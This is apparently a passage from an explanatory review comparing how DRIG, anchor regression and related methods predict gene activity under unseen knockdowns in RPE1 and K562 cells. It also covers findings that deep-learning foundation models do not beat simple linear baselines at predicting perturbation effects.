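Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb had already tested DRIG on the same collection of experiments, using RPE1 cells, a line from the human retina. They chose this line because its data focus on genes thought to be important and its cells tend to respond more to perturbation. They used measurements of the ten most active genes, with one as the outcome and nine as predictors. They trained on 11,485 unperturbed cells and ten knockdown environments, one for each gene, with 100 to 500 cells in each.

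Every test environment was the knockdown of a gene outside these ten. From several hundred environments, Shen and colleagues chose the 50 on which least squares, fitted to unperturbed cells, did worst. DRIG's largest error over the 50 fell as γ rose and changed little once γ exceeded about 5. The other error quantiles they plotted also fell. Anchor regression behaved similarly but generally had a larger worst-case error. Shen and colleagues attribute this to changes in variance, which anchor regression does not use.

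These results are compatible with the K562 experiment, where DRIG did well even though the silenced genes were new, because silencing a new gene does not necessarily shift the data in a new direction. In DRIG's linear model, knocking down each of the ten measured genes, including the outcome, covers every direction in which those genes can shift. Silencing any other gene can affect the predictions only by changing the measured genes, so its shift is a combination of shifts that occurred in training. This corresponds to Kostin and colleagues' test with 0 percent unseen cells, where DRIG was also among the best methods.

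The test environments were chosen because least squares predicted poorly on them, so it looks worse than it would on a random selection. This matters less for the comparison between DRIG and anchor regression. The results above γ = 5 are stable for the worst case across 50 environments, but Shen and colleagues warn that the choice of γ could still matter greatly for a particular knockdown.

They also gave an adaptive version of DRIG a few labelled cells from the test distribution, which here was a mixture of all 50 environments. With relatively few of these cells, it had a lower error than every method that used only training data. It was also more accurate and more stable than least squares fitted to the labelled test cells alone, though this advantage shrank as the number of cells grew. In a later version of the analysis, which adds a second adaptive variant, Shen and colleagues report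 the same advantage over the methods without test data. Labelled test cells provide outcomes observed after the new shift, which models A and B lack.

Yang and colleagues use the same RPE1 design but vary the number of training environments. The number matters because, in the linear model, fewer than ten knockdowns cannot cover every direction in which ten measured genes can shift, so silencing a gene outside the ten can move them in a direction absent from training. Yang and colleagues report that DRIG combined with their own penalty for uneven errors, computed separately in each environment, had the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

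The result is encouraging but does not guarantee good predictions for unseen directions. The added penalty protects against changes in how often different predictor values occur, as long as the relation between X and Y stays fixed. A knockdown in a new direction can change that relation. The penalty protects against this only if it also leads to the causal function, which requires the further assumptions described earlier.

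Berarducci and colleagues also apply their two-environment method to the RPE1 data. They report that it can predict stably across a broad class of perturbed environments even after training on a limited set. If one training environment is unperturbed and the other has a single additive knockdown, the two differ along only one line in the linear model. Most other knockdowns then shift the data in a new direction, which the method's worst-case formula does not cover. Stable predictions on those cells would be evidence about these particular genes, since the formula does not guarantee such stability.

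The designs therefore test different things, even though all four use cells from the same collection of experiments.

| Study | Cell line | Perturbations in training | Does the test contain new directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kostin and colleagues | K562 | One of three predictors silenced | Yes, in a controlled share of cells |
| Shen and colleagues | RPE1 | All ten measured genes silenced, one at a time | New genes, but no new directions if effects are linear |
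| Yang and colleagues | RPE1 | A varying number of environments | Possible when training includes fewer than ten knockdowns |
| Berarducci and colleagues | RPE1 | Two environments | Yes, for any shift outside the differences between the two |

Error values from different studies do not give a direct ranking of the methods, because the cell lines, outcomes and predictors differ. An average error over mixed test sets is also not comparable with the error in the worst of 50 selected environments.

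### Predicting a knockout that nobody has performed

In the experiments above, the predictor receives the activity of some genes in the perturbed cells and estimates the activity of one more. In a harder task, it receives only the name of a gene that was never silenced in the training data, and must estimate how the activity of all the other genes would change if that gene were silenced. Several groups have trained large neural networks for this task.

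*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple rules. Foundation models are networks that first learn from very large collections of cells and then adapt to a particular task. None of the seven models did better than the simple rules in tests on changes to one gene and to two genes at once.

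One of those rules predicts the effect of perturbing two genes by adding the changes from perturbing each gene separately. If both separate perturbations occurred in training, their sum lies in the directions seen there, so there is reason to expect a linear model to predict it well. No such sum is available for a gene that no one perturbed. A network's predictions must then rely on the assumption that genes with similar behaviour in unperturbed cells also have similar effects when silenced, which data from unperturbed cells alone cannot confirm.

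Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also found that gene features learned on large collections of unperturbed cells improved a linear model's predictions only a little. Features learned in perturbation experiments on another cell line improved them more. Such experiments can supply the missing direction if silencing a gene has similar effects in both cell lines.
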